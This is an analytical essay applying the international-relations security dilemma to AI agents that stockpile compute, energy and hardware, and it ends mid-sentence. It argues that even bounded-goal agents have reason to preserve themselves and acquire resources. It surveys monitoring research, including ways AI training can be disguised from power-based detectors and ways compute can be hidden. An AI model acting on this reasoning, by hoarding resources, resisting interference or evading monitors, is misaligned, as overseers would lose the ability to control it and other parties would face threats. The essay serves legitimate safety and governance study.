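# The security dilemma among AI agents that accumulate resources

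## What is the security dilemma, and why might AI agents face it?

In international relations theory, the security dilemma is a situation in which many of the ways one actor can make itself safer make others less safe. Suppose a state that fears invasion enlarges its army. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the larger army is meant for defence or attack, so it enlarges its own. Both end up poorer and no safer, although neither wanted anything that belonged to the other. Political scientists use the idea to explain how states with compatible aims still fall into arms races and wars.

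The same reasoning may apply to AI agents, meaning software systems that pursue goals over long periods with little supervision. Such agents would need computing power ("compute"), electricity, and the buildings and networks that support them. An agent that expected interference might hold more of these resources than its task requires. If several agents do this, each one's precautionary stockpile could threaten the others.

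### Where the idea comes from

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He started from anarchy, which in this literature means the absence of any authority able to enforce agreements among the actors, not disorder. Groups that live side by side under anarchy have to worry about being attacked. To escape the power of others, they acquire more power themselves, which makes the others less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst. Herz called this a vicious circle and thought it had arisen wherever groups had lived under anarchy.

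The British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same predicament in *History and Human Relations* (1951), but he emphasized a different cause. As Booth and Wheeler (2008) explain in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, Herz thought that fear created a structure of conflict between groups, while Butterfield thought that people who know their own intentions are peaceful cannot imagine how anyone else could find them threatening. This difference matters especially for AI agents. If Butterfield is right, a sufficiently good reasoner might escape the dilemma by modelling the other side's fear. If Herz is right, even a perfect understanding of that fear may not help, because the fear is reasonable.

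The definition above comes from Jervis (1978), *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, which gave the idea the form most scholars now know. Within a country, a householder can put bars on the windows or move to a quieter street without threatening the neighbours. States can rarely protect themselves without threatening others. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy able to do that could also raid any coast and cut off anyone's trade. When Germany began building a large fleet before the First World War, British ministers objected that it could only be a weapon against Britain. Jervis thinks they were half right, but overlooked that German colonies and trade had always been vulnerable to the British fleet.

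### The Stag Hunt

Jervis used a story from Rousseau to show how actors who agree on what they want can still fail to get it. A group of hunters surrounds a stag. If they all hold their positions, they catch it and everyone eats well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter would most like them all to hold and share the stag. His second choice is to chase a rabbit alone, his third is for everyone to chase rabbits, and his last is to stay at his post while another man chases one. No hunter gains by leaving if the others hold, but each will hold only if he expects the rest to. He may doubt that they understand the plan, can resist a rabbit, or trust each other. If he voices these doubts, he gives the others a new reason to doubt him.

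Jervis labelled the outcomes by the actor's own move first and the other's second, with C for cooperating and D for defecting, so that CD means "I held and the other ran". He gave only the order of preference. With numbers attached, the logic becomes a threshold. If p is the probability that the other cooperates, holding is the better choice when

p > (DD − CD) / [(CC − DC) + (DD − CD)].

Suppose the payoffs are CC = 4, DC = 3, DD = 2 and CD = 1. A hunter should then hold if he thinks the other is more likely than not to hold. Now suppose a hunter who goes home empty-handed today will starve, so the payoff for holding alone falls to CD = −7. The stag is worth as much as before and the hunters like each other no less, but each should now hold only if he is more than 90 percent sure the other will. Cooperation is also harder in larger groups. With more than two hunters, p is the chance that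 all the others hold. If ten companions each hold with 90 percent probability, independently of one another, all ten will hold only about 35 percent of the time.

This is why Jervis held that the harm from being exploited, CD, drives the dilemma most. A state that can survive being cheated or surprised can wait to see what others do. After the Napoleonic Wars Britain, an island with stable politics, took a relaxed view of upheavals on the Continent, since it could still stop an aggressor once the aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to intervene early in its neighbours' internal affairs. An AI agent that one successful intrusion could erase is in Austria's position, while one with well-hidden backups is closer to Britain's.

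In the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike the Stag Hunt, each side does best by defecting whatever the other does, so greed as well as fear works against cooperation. The Stag Hunt fits security seekers, actors that want only to keep what they have. But officials do not always recognize which game they are in. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on rival railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It described what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone, and if both built, in which case Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. It omitted the option of neither side building, and recommended that Britain build.

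Jervis also listed reasons why cooperation between states is harder than in the stag hunt. One is that a partner satisfied today may not be satisfied tomorrow, and no government can bind its successors. Another is that a state that depends on foreign supplies will try to control their source, even if it would much rather not, because no authority can guarantee access in wartime. Jervis counts this among the reasons for Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. Each acquisition then needs protection too. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found a new sphere to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India. Jervis kept the need to control supplies separate from the security dilemma, but Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), treats it as an integral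 part. Glaser's approach seems better suited to AI agents that depend on others for electricity.

### Two variables and four worlds

If the dilemma were always this severe, war would be close to permanent, and it isn't. Jervis explained the variation mainly with two variables.

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack successfully, compared with defending successfully, with a given amount of resources. When defense has the advantage, an actor can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, so each reaction is smaller than the last and the competition fades. When attack has the advantage, an actor has to answer with a larger build-up, so the competition escalates, and in a crisis each side also gains an advantage by striking first.

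Distinguishability is the degree to which an observer can tell preparations for defense from preparations for attack. When the two look different, an actor can arm itself without threatening anyone, and actors that mean harm reveal it by what they build. Jervis argued that an advantage for defense only eases the dilemma, whereas a clear difference between defensive and offensive postures nearly eliminates it.

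Together they give four possible worlds.

| | Offense-dominant | Defense-dominant |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | *Doubly dangerous.* Security seekers buy what aggressors buy and gain by striking first. Case: Europe before 1914, as its leaders understood it. | *Dilemma present, but security needs may be compatible.* Arms still alarm others, though less than they protect their owner. Case: most periods of history, when forts stood alongside mobile armies. |
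| **Preparations can be told apart** | *No dilemma, but aggression possible.* Peaceful actors can show what they are and get warning of the others, yet defense is costly. Case (hypothetical): missile submarines in seas where an enemy can easily find them. | *Doubly stable.* Security seekers have no reason to buy offensive arms, and an actor that buys them reveals itself. Case: missile submarines that nobody can find. |

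The nuclear examples show that a small technical change can move the actors from one box to another. If two powers keep land-based missiles in hardened silos and each missile carries a single warhead, an attacker has to use more than one missile to destroy one of the enemy's, so a first strike leaves it worse off. If each missile instead carries several independently aimed warheads, one missile can destroy several, and whoever fires first wins the exchange. In both cases the missiles serve equally well for retaliation and surprise attack, so an observer learns little from counting them.

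Missiles on submarines differ in the other variable, whether offensive and defensive forces can be told apart. These missiles can't be used to find the other side's submarines. That takes separate forces, which a state that wants only to be safe can decline to build. Other states can see that decision and treat it as evidence of its intentions. Strictly speaking, neither side can defend its cities in any of these cases. The certainty of retaliation protects them, and Jervis counted this as equivalent to an advantage for defense.

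Jervis used Europe before 1914 as an example twice. Its leaders expected short wars that the attacker would win, so they raced to arm and rushed to mobilize. But trenches and machine guns actually gave defense an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis argued that the doubly stable world would have existed then if decision-makers had understood the technology they already had. So the world actors live in depends partly on their beliefs about it. AI agents would have no past wars among AI agents on which to base such beliefs.

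### Bounded goals and the demand for resources

All of this presupposes actors that care about surviving and about keeping what they have. States plainly do. Why should a piece of software?

The usual answer comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any system that pursues a goal will develop what he called drives, including drives to protect itself from harm and to acquire resources. His argument does not assume that the system has emotions or a survival instinct. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced each drive to a conditional about a machine that plays chess. For example, if the machine's goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help it play better, then it should try to get more resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the general version as the instrumental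 convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent continues to exist, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own existence.

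Bostrom's examples of possible goals were to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the digits of pi indefinitely, and to maximize the number of paperclips. He listed them together to show how unlike human motives an artificial agent's could be. For the security dilemma they need separating. Counting the sand on one island is a bounded goal: a limited amount of resources meets it fully, and after that the agent has no reason to want more for its own sake. Pi and paperclips are different. There is always another digit or another paperclip, so an agent with either goal is an unbounded maximizer, and more resources always serve it better. In the vocabulary that Glaser uses for states in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, an unbounded maximizer is greedy. It would expand even if it were perfectly safe. A bounded agent whose goal is already provided for is a security seeker.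 (The distinction also separates two rival accounts of conflict, the spiral model, in which security seekers frighten each other into ever larger preparations, and the deterrence model, in which a greedy actor attacks because others looked weak.)

The security dilemma is a reason to doubt that AI agents with bounded goals are harmless. Some writers apply the argument about accumulating resources only to agents with unbounded final goals, and the encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence* defines the tendency that way. On their view, a designer could make agents safe simply by giving them modest goals.

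Suppose an agent's only goal is to keep one archive intact for a hundred years, with at least a 99 percent chance of success. If accidents are the only hazard, the agent needs few resources. It could store three copies at distant sites, check them every month and replace any that has failed. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, independently of the others, all three will fail in the same month about once in a million months. The chance of losing the archive over the 1,200 months of a century is then about 0.12 percent. That is well below the 1 percent the goal allows, so the agent doesn't need a fourth copy.

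If other agents could break into its systems, cut off its power or take over its hardware, the copies would no longer fail independently, because an attacker able to take one site could plausibly take all three in the same week. If the chance of a successful attack is 1 percent a year, the archive has about a 37 percent chance of surviving the century (0.99^100). Getting back to 99 percent would require cutting the yearly risk to about one in ten thousand, a hundredfold reduction that more copies of the same kind would not achieve. The agent might reduce the risk with compute for watching the network, its own generators, spare hardware of a different design, sites out of the other agents' reach, and perhaps the means to disable an attacker before it finishes.

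Omohundro described part of this response in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), where he argued that systems will replicate themselves and spread the copies out as protection against damage. When there are rivals, the agent can no longer work out how much is enough from its own task, because the answer depends on what the other agents have. Its demand for resources now rises with everyone else's, even though the archive is no larger and the goal is as bounded as before. From outside, a data center with its own power supply, a large reserve of compute and software for disabling intruders is also hard to recognize as an archive.

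The "at least 99 percent" threshold in the example matters because an agent ordered to make the archive's survival as likely as possible could always reduce the risk a little further. That agent would behave rather like an unbounded maximizer, even though the archive never grows.

Bostrom argued in 2014 that instrumental convergence gives reason to expect existential catastrophe as the default outcome of creating a machine superintelligence. Not everyone accepts that most goals lead to resource acquisition, however. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test this thesis, imagining an agent whose desires are selected at random. He concluded that we should consider such an agent no more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival or its acquisition of resources. Defenders of the thesis could reply that convergence concerns getting into a better position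 for later choices, which a model of a single decision cannot capture. The archive example holds either way, because that agent's desires are not random. Its task lasts a century, and it fails if someone destroys what it guards. The example supports a narrower and safer claim than Bostrom's, that agents with long-lasting goals and vulnerable means have reason to protect those means when others can threaten them.

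### From states to AI agents

To carry Jervis's argument over, one has to say what plays the part of each of its elements.

| Element | Among states | Among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | No world government enforces treaties | No operator, court or technical protocol reliably enforces agreements among the agents |
| Territory | Land, population and borders | The data centers, hardware, energy supply and network access on which an agent's goal depends |
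| Arms | Armies, fleets and missiles | Compute and software that can disrupt or take over another agent's systems, and reserves that an agent could turn to that use |
| Intentions | What a government wants, now and under its successors | An agent's goal and its plans for its resources, now and after any modification |

The condition in the anarchy row may often not hold. If a company can switch off both agents, or a court can make their owners pay for damage, the agents are more like householders who bar their windows but live under a government than like states. The dilemma arises only to the extent that such control is missing or too slow.

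Territory is also an imperfect match, because a state is tied to a place. Bostrom points out that software agents can switch bodies and make exact duplicates, so the survival of any particular copy may matter little to them. They have reason to protect their goal and the means of pursuing it. This could make them much harder to destroy than states, which would ease the dilemma by Jervis's reasoning about how much a state loses when it is exploited. But it would not ease the dilemma for an agent guarding something like the archive, if what it guards sits on hardware that others can reach.

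Booth and Wheeler trace the dilemma among states to two sources of uncertainty: weapons are ambiguous, and no government can fully know what another is thinking. A shield, for example, looks defensive until its owner also carries a sword. Both sources clearly have counterparts among AI agents, though the second may be weaker for them than for governments. No head of government can let others verify their goals, but Bostrom suggests that an AI agent might make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify that it has this goal.

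The application to AI agents is a theoretical extension, and few works are dedicated to it. Jervis wrote about states, using evidence from diplomatic history and nuclear strategy, and how well the analogy holds is disputed. The nearest broad treatment is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. It describes the risks from interacting AI systems as "systematically underappreciated and understudied" and sorts failures into miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and unwanted collusion. The security dilemma would come under conflict, and several risk factors that the report lists separately contribute to it: private information, feedback loops between systems that adapt to each other, and the difficulty of making credible commitments.

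Hammond and colleagues also warn that aligning each AI agent with the people it serves will not prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. If Jervis's argument carries over to AI agents, even shared interests may not be enough to secure cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, the hunters' interests don't diverge, but they can still fail to cooperate and end up with rabbits instead of a stag.

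## Can a stockpile of compute, energy and infrastructure show what it is for?

At the interwar disarmament conferences, diplomats spent much of their time trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought this impossible, since the answer depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. The British Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that practical people could see that some weapons were clearly offensive or clearly defensive, even if nobody could draw an exact line between the two. Jervis mostly agreed with Simon. He accepted that almost no weapon is useful only for attack, but thought that a few are almost exclusively defensive, and that for many others we can at least judge which use predominates.

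Jervis's main test was mobility. Defending means keeping others out of one's own territory, so anything that can do this but can't enter theirs is purely defensive. Forts, fixed guns and warning systems pass the test. So does Russia's unusual railway gauge, which hindered invaders without threatening anyone. Jervis counted weapons that rely on surprise as almost always offensive. Anti-aircraft missiles are harder to classify. They look defensive because they can only hit planes that come within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses covering the battlefield.

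### Railways and missiles

The 1903 British army memorandum that left out the option of building no railway also describes an early case of dual-use infrastructure. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered a line from Quetta, in British India, to the border region of Seistan. He wrote that Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if only Britain built a railway, and that Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage if only Russia built one. But a railway to Seistan would carry troops equally well whichever side built it. Nicholson inferred each line's purpose from its owner, and a Russian officer could have made the same argument with the two countries swapped.

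Land-based nuclear missiles have the same ambiguity, because they suit retaliation and surprise attack equally well. The equipment around them is more revealing. Jervis classed hardened silos and warning systems as purely defensive, because neither makes a first strike easier. He classed highly accurate warheads and city defenses as mainly offensive, since city defenses would let a state attack without fearing retaliation. Even a very large number of missiles is weak evidence of intent, because a state that wants a large safety margin may build as many as a state planning a first strike.

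The ambiguity largely disappears when missiles are on submarines, because only forces separate from the missiles can find the other side's submarines. Each side can therefore build as many missiles as it likes without giving the other a reason to respond. But Jervis saw two difficulties. A state that wants to know whether its own submarines are safe has to study how an enemy might find them, so even a peaceful state has a reason to do anti-submarine research. Anti-submarine forces also have other uses, such as protecting merchant ships.

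He also reported two objections from people who thought the United States had to match any Soviet build-up, even if American submarines were safe. One was that other countries might take the number of missiles as a measure of power and will. The other was that a state with more missiles could win a slow war of limited strikes. If either is right, a state needs the same forces to protect itself as to change the status quo, so observers can't distinguish defensive forces from offensive ones. Jervis answered that both objections depend on what decision-makers believe, and that the United States could weaken those beliefs by consistently rejecting them.

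For AI agents, the comparison suggests looking for an equivalent of anti-submarine forces, something that an attacker needs and a defender does not. The size of the stockpile is unlikely to meet that condition.

### How much should a stockpile raise suspicion?

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that another agent is hostile, and then sees it build a large stockpile. Suppose also that 90 percent of hostile agents would build one, and that 80 percent of peaceful agents would too, for protection. Out of 1,000 such agents, 100 are hostile and 90 of those build a stockpile, while 900 are peaceful and 720 of those build one. So 90 of the 810 agents with stockpiles are hostile, which is about 11 percent, and seeing the stockpile should barely change the observer's estimate.

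Now suppose 90 percent of hostile agents show a certain sign, but only 10 percent of peaceful ones do. Among the same 1,000 agents, 90 hostile and 90 peaceful agents show it, so the chance that an agent with the sign is hostile is 50 percent, up from 10 percent without that information. Only 10 hostile agents lack the sign, compared with 810 peaceful ones, so an agent without it has about a 1 percent chance of being hostile.

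The general rule, which statisticians call Bayes' theorem, is easiest to use with odds:

odds of hostility after seeing the sign = odds before × P(sign | hostile) / P(sign | peaceful).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, for the stockpile and 0.9/0.1, or 9, for the stronger sign. These percentages are invented, but the rule shows why more evidence of the same kind helps little. Five independent observations, each with the stockpile's ratio of 1.125, would raise suspicion only to about 17 percent. Such observations would rarely be independent anyway, because an agent that buys chips also needs electricity to run them and a building to put them in.

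Even an 11 percent chance of hostility can change what the observer does. In the Stag Hunt, the hunter who would starve if he came home with nothing holds his post only if he is more than 90 percent sure his companion will hold too. If every hostile companion runs and every peaceful one holds, he is indifferent between holding and running at a 10 percent chance that his companion is hostile, and he runs at 11 percent.

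### Fungibility and conversion time

Whether a stockpile can reveal its purpose depends partly on its fungibility, the ease with which a resource acquired for one use can be turned to another. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied a closely related problem, how states tell each other's military activities from civilian ones. They considered four attributes of a technology:

- its physical characteristics, such as the size and construction that set a warship apart from a merchant ship;
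- its development pathway, meaning whether the civilian and military versions need the same equipment and manufacturing methods;
- its pattern of deployment, as when space rockets stood in the open while military missiles sat in underground silos;
- the speed of conversion from civilian to military use.

An AI agent can use its resources to do its task, to protect that task, or to attack. An observer's job is therefore harder than the one Vaynman and Volpe describe, because even proof that a reserve isn't for the task would leave open whether it is for defense or attack.

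Conversion time matters because it sets how much warning others get:

warning = conversion time − time taken to notice.

Observers who check once a month and need three months to respond have at least two months to spare if conversion takes six months. If it takes an hour, monthly checks give no useful warning. The times in the table are rough estimates based on what would have to change, not measurements.

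| Resource | What defense needs | What attack needs | Conversion time | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Capacity to watch networks, check backups and test the agent's own software | Capacity to search other agents' systems for flaws and to run many intrusions at once | Minutes to hours if the software exists; weeks or months to train a new model | Number of chips, power draw and, to some extent, the kind of work |
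| Energy | A supply that others can't cut off, with reserves for outages | Power for the attacking machines, or control of a supply that others need | None for the electricity itself; years to add large plants | Power plants, transmission lines, fuel deliveries, heat |
| Chip fabrication | Replacement chips if suppliers stop selling | More chips than rivals can obtain, or the power to deny them chips | None for general-purpose chips; months to years for a new design | Plants under construction, purchases of specialized equipment |
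| Data centers | Several sites, so that losing one isn't fatal | Concentrated compute with fast outside connections | Hours to use an existing connection differently; a year or more to build a large site | Buildings, cooling and grid connections, but not what the machines are doing |
| Robotics | Machines that repair and guard the agent's own sites | Machines that can reach other agents' sites | Minutes for new software; months to replace fixed machines with mobile ones | Size, range, number and area of operation |

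Compute is the easiest of these resources to repurpose, because its owner can switch a processor from defense to attack by running a different program. The same may be true of the AI systems running on it. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) describes advanced AI systems as generally neutral between offense and defense, and argues that whether they harm or protect depends on how people develop, deploy and control them. It also argues that systems that are easy to modify help defenders respond quickly to new threats, but are just as easy to repurpose for harm.

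An agent's energy supply indicates how much it could do, but not what it intends to do. A site can't run more processors than its power supply supports, so observers who know the supply can estimate the most compute it could run. Taking energy can also cause conflict, whatever the motive. An agent that takes over a power plant to protect its archive still leaves less electricity for neighbours that depended on the plant.

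Chip fabrication should give the longest warning because plants take years to build. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach about AI, describes the semiconductor supply chain as concentrated and often brittle, so observers could watch a small number of suppliers. But they would learn only that an agent will soon have more chips. If the chips are general-purpose, the agent can decide what to do with them after they arrive.

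A large data center is easy to notice, but its purpose is hard to determine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests finding undeclared ones with satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and inspections. But as Daley points out, a single cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs at the same time. The network connection may be more revealing than the building, because a site with no link to the outside can't attack anyone over a network. However, few useful sites could do without a link, since even an archive needs some way for people to read it.

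Jervis's test of mobility suits robotics better than any other resource. A robot arm bolted to the floor of a repair shop can't reach another agent's data center, though it can help build machines that move. A general-purpose robot that walks or drives might repair its owner's cooling pumps or break another agent's. Vaynman and Volpe note that many military drones look the same as civilian ones.

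The resources that take longest to build therefore show mainly how much an agent can do. How it will use them depends largely on its software, which changes fastest, so observers could have years of warning that an agent is becoming powerful but almost no warning that it has decided to attack.

### Searching for flaws to patch or to exploit

Security research is probably the hardest case. Most large programs contain flaws that let an outsider do something the owner never intended. An AI agent can find them by reading the code, running it and looking for cases where it misbehaves. Whoever maintains the program can use a description of the flaw to write a patch, and anyone else can use it to break in. Until then, an agent looking for flaws to patch can do the same work on the same processors as one looking for flaws to exploit. If two agents run the same operating system, either one that searches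 its own systems for flaws is also searching the other's.

A peaceful agent may be unable to confine itself to plainly defensive work, such as patching and monitoring. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that such work won't be enough. In the past, a shortage of skilled people limited how many targets attackers could study closely. AI agents remove much of that limit, because each attempt takes so little effort that an attacker can tolerate failing at most of them. Safeguards that developers build into their models do not stop an attacker who runs a separate model. Tools that detect flaws are also poor at predicting which ones attackers will use and how. They conclude that defenders must develop offensive skill themselves.

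This is a position paper about criminals attacking human organizations, and its claim that such attacks are inevitable is a forecast. But if the argument is right and also holds between AI agents, offensive skill can't distinguish aggressors from defenders in the Bayesian example. Nearly every competent defender would have it, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Similarly, a peaceful state needs to do anti-submarine research to learn whether its own submarines are safe.

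Zhuo and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which developers would restrict offensive agents to audited test environments and use what those agents discover to train others that can only defend. This would make offensive and defensive capabilities somewhat easier to tell apart, because observers could check whether offensive skill stays inside the test environment. However, the remedy requires an auditor that everyone trusts, and under anarchy there may be none.

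How an agent handles the software flaws it finds may indicate its intentions. An agent that reports flaws in shared software helps others protect themselves and gives up a possible means of attacking them. But observers see only the flaws it reports, not those it keeps secret. A peaceful agent also has good reason to keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready.

A peaceful agent may want offensive tools as well as knowledge. Jervis gave three conditions under which a state that is content with what it has will still want offensive weapons. Attack may have such a great advantage that defense is too expensive. The state may need to recover territory lost at the start of a war. Or it may need to attack to make the enemy accept peace or to keep a promise to an ally. An AI agent could similarly need intrusive tools to recover hardware that another agent has seized, or to disable an attacker that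 would otherwise keep attacking.

### What can outside monitoring detect?

Most work on monitoring compute concerns agreements between governments, or between a government and a company, but AI agents could in principle use the same tools to learn about each other. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between measuring how much computing was done, classifying what kind of work it was, and verifying specific properties of that work without access to the code or data.

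Even the amount of computing is hard to establish from outside. Every operation uses energy, but the energy per operation varies with conditions that the operator controls, so a power meter alone reveals little about how much computing is hidden. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on Nvidia A100 processors. In the worst case, their upper bound on the hidden work was slightly more than the machine's whole capacity at its declared settings. When they gave the verifier much more information, including the ability to re-run the declared work under observed conditions, the bound fell to about 6 percent of capacity. A meter is therefore useful mainly when the operator cooperates or submits to restrictions.

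Classifying a processor's work has gone better. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 processor. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering seventeen language models and twenty-five non-AI workloads. A classifier used these traces to tell whether the processor was training a model, running a finished one (inference) or doing non-AI work, and it was right 97 percent of the time on models that were not in its training data. The probe doesn't rely on reports from the operator's software, but someone needs physical access to attach it. When the researchers tried to disguise training as inference, some disguises worked much better than others, and all of them slowed the training.

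A meter for a whole facility would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that looks for the regular rhythm of training, in which processors alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Training can be hidden from it, but in small-scale tests the most effective disguise took two to four times the normal compute to reach the same result. The evidence comes from synthetic data, not a real facility, and other work with a similar rhythm also sets off the detector.

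A detection rate of 96 percent with 1 percent false alarms gives a likelihood ratio of 96, far higher than the 9 in the Bayesian example, but this is evidence about whether the facility is training a model. If peaceful and hostile agents train models equally often, detecting training is no evidence about hostility. The trained model might check an archive for damage or break into another agent's archive. The same problem arises when an agent runs a finished model, since monitoring its own network and attacking another's could both count as inference.

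*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes an approach that comes closer to identifying purpose. An inspector reviews the code while measuring the chips' power draw, which gives a signature of the approved activity. Afterwards the inspector monitors only the power and checks that it stays close to the signature. The inspector learns the purpose by reading the code, which raises separate questions about what agents can show each other. The method also needs a signature that is hard to imitate, and Scher and Thiergart warn that many ways of using such measurements to tell training from inference look easy to fool.

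### Features that an attacker might copy or a defender might hide

The physical design of a stockpile may reveal more about its purpose than the work its machines do. The obvious features to examine are its size, location, hardening, backups, dispersal and specialized hardware. How much each one reveals depends on whether an attacker could copy the peaceful version and whether a defender could show it without giving up too much.

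Observers have often treated a stockpile larger than any plausible need as a warning. In January 1939 Mussolini told British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain answered that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. He was right to be suspicious. But this inference requires knowing how much is enough, and Jervis warns that states tend to underestimate how threatening they look to others. An agent that thinks itself harmless will therefore tend to underestimate what its neighbours need. The need also depends on the goal, which observers may not know. An agent that must keep its archive safe with 99.99 percent probability could want far more protection than one that accepts 99 percent. A patient attacker could also keep its stockpile just below the level that causes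 alarm.

Location can be a sign of intent. In 1906 Britain dismissed a Russian complaint about British activities in a district of Persia, reasoning that the district mattered strategically to Russia only if Russia wanted to attack the Indian frontier or put pressure on Britain. Jervis observed more generally that transport facilities with no commercial value alarm others because the only remaining explanation is military. An AI agent's neighbours could similarly ask why it was buying land next to their power plant. They could learn much less from location about attacks over a network, because these can come from anywhere and an attacker could easily choose an innocent-looking site.

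Hardening protects an agent's systems without making it easier to break into someone else's. But attackers want protection too. Jervis noted that criminals as well as policemen can use bulletproof vests. In 1936 the German Foreign Minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border and the countries of Central Europe understood that France could not enter, they would feel very differently about their foreign policies. The fortifications would free Germany to act elsewhere. Hardening therefore does little to show that an agent is peaceful. A lack of hardening might reveal more, because a large force that can't survive an attack is useful mainly for striking first.

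Backups are more reassuring, because a copy of an archive on a disconnected storage device can't attack anyone. But an attacker would also want backups, to survive retaliation, and a defender has a strong reason to hide the location of its own, since a rival that finds them can destroy them. Missile submarines suggest a compromise, because their owner can reveal how many there are and what they carry without revealing where they are. An AI agent, however, would find it hard to prove that a hidden site contains only storage without letting anyone visit it.

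Dispersing hardware over many sites makes it harder to destroy, but also harder to count. Baker, Kulp and colleagues identify training spread over many small clusters as a challenge for inspections. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether states could hide compute on the seabed, and whether heat, sound or visual surveillance would expose it. It remains unclear whether anyone could build such sites on the scale needed to train the most advanced models. If it were possible, an agent protecting itself and an agent preparing a surprise attack would both have reason to use them.

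Specialized hardware looks like the best candidate. A chip that can only verify stored files is something like the Russian railway gauge, which made the railways useful to their owner but nearly useless for invasion. An attacker could buy such chips too, although they wouldn't help it attack, so others should take reassurance from an agent having few general-purpose chips rather than from its having specialized ones. Jervis made the same point about forts, arguing that a country that owned little besides fortifications could hardly threaten its neighbours. However, an agent that limits itself in this way would struggle to adapt to new kinds of attack and, if Zhuo and colleagues are right, would lack a skill it needs.

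Even a good sign of hostility becomes less informative when attackers imitate peaceful agents. Suppose 90 percent of attackers used to show the sign, but they learn to suppress it and only 30 percent still do, while 10 percent of peaceful agents show it as before. Seeing the sign now raises the probability that an agent is hostile from 10 percent to 25 percent, rather than to 50 percent. An agent without the sign has about an 8 percent chance of being hostile, up from 1 percent, so peaceful agents lose most of the benefit of not showing it.

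Inspection might prevent such deception, but it would also reveal things that a defender needs to keep secret. Vaynman and Volpe found that this problem is worst for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. For example, an inspector who checks that a civilian drone factory makes no armed drones also learns where and how the country could produce military drones in wartime. In their data on twenty-four technologies, states failed to reach arms control agreements over almost every technology of this kind, including drones, cyber weapons and space capabilities. Military and civilian nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses, so states could accept intensive inspections that revealed little about anything else. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same framework to AI and concludes that arms control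 for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. General-purpose compute is also widely used, and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

Daley thinks better monitoring could make agreement harder. A party that fears what others might infer from its data will restrict what it shares. The others are then less certain about it and ask for more access, which increases the original fear. Better analysis tools help the others detect violations, but also help them extract secrets from the data they receive. He proposes designing monitoring so that it reveals only the answer to the agreed question, and so that the inspected party can check what the monitor collected and kept. For AI agents, the agreed question might be whether a site holds general-purpose processors, and the monitor would disclose nothing about the site's defenses. He says it is still conjecture whether these limits would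 hold against a state determined to defeat them.

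## Does attack or defense have the advantage among AI agents?

Jervis divided this question into two. The first is whether, when one side spends another dollar on forces it could use to attack, the other must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to stay as safe as before. The second is whether, given the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to let the other side strike first.

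The dollar question matters most for arms races, because the answer determines how much one side must build in response to the other's build-up. Whether striking first gives an advantage matters most in a crisis. Jervis gave the example of a policeman in a dark alley facing a suspect who appears to be holding a weapon. Although the two have never been in an arms race, each may fear that he will be shot if he waits.

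The two answers can differ, as they did in Europe in 1914. The armies believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilization and gain a decisive lead. The navies knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications would defeat an attacker, so they prepared to defend themselves. Britain and Germany had spent years competing to build warships, yet neither felt much pressure to use them first.

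Breaking into a rival AI agent's systems may take few resources, but striking first gains little if the rival has backups that no attack can reach. Alternatively, defense may generally take few resources, but an agent that has found a flaw in a rival's software has a reason to attack immediately, because it can use the flaw only until the rival finds and patches it.

### How success depends on what each side invests

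Economists who study conflict use contest success functions, formulas that give each side's chance of winning from what each has invested. A common one is

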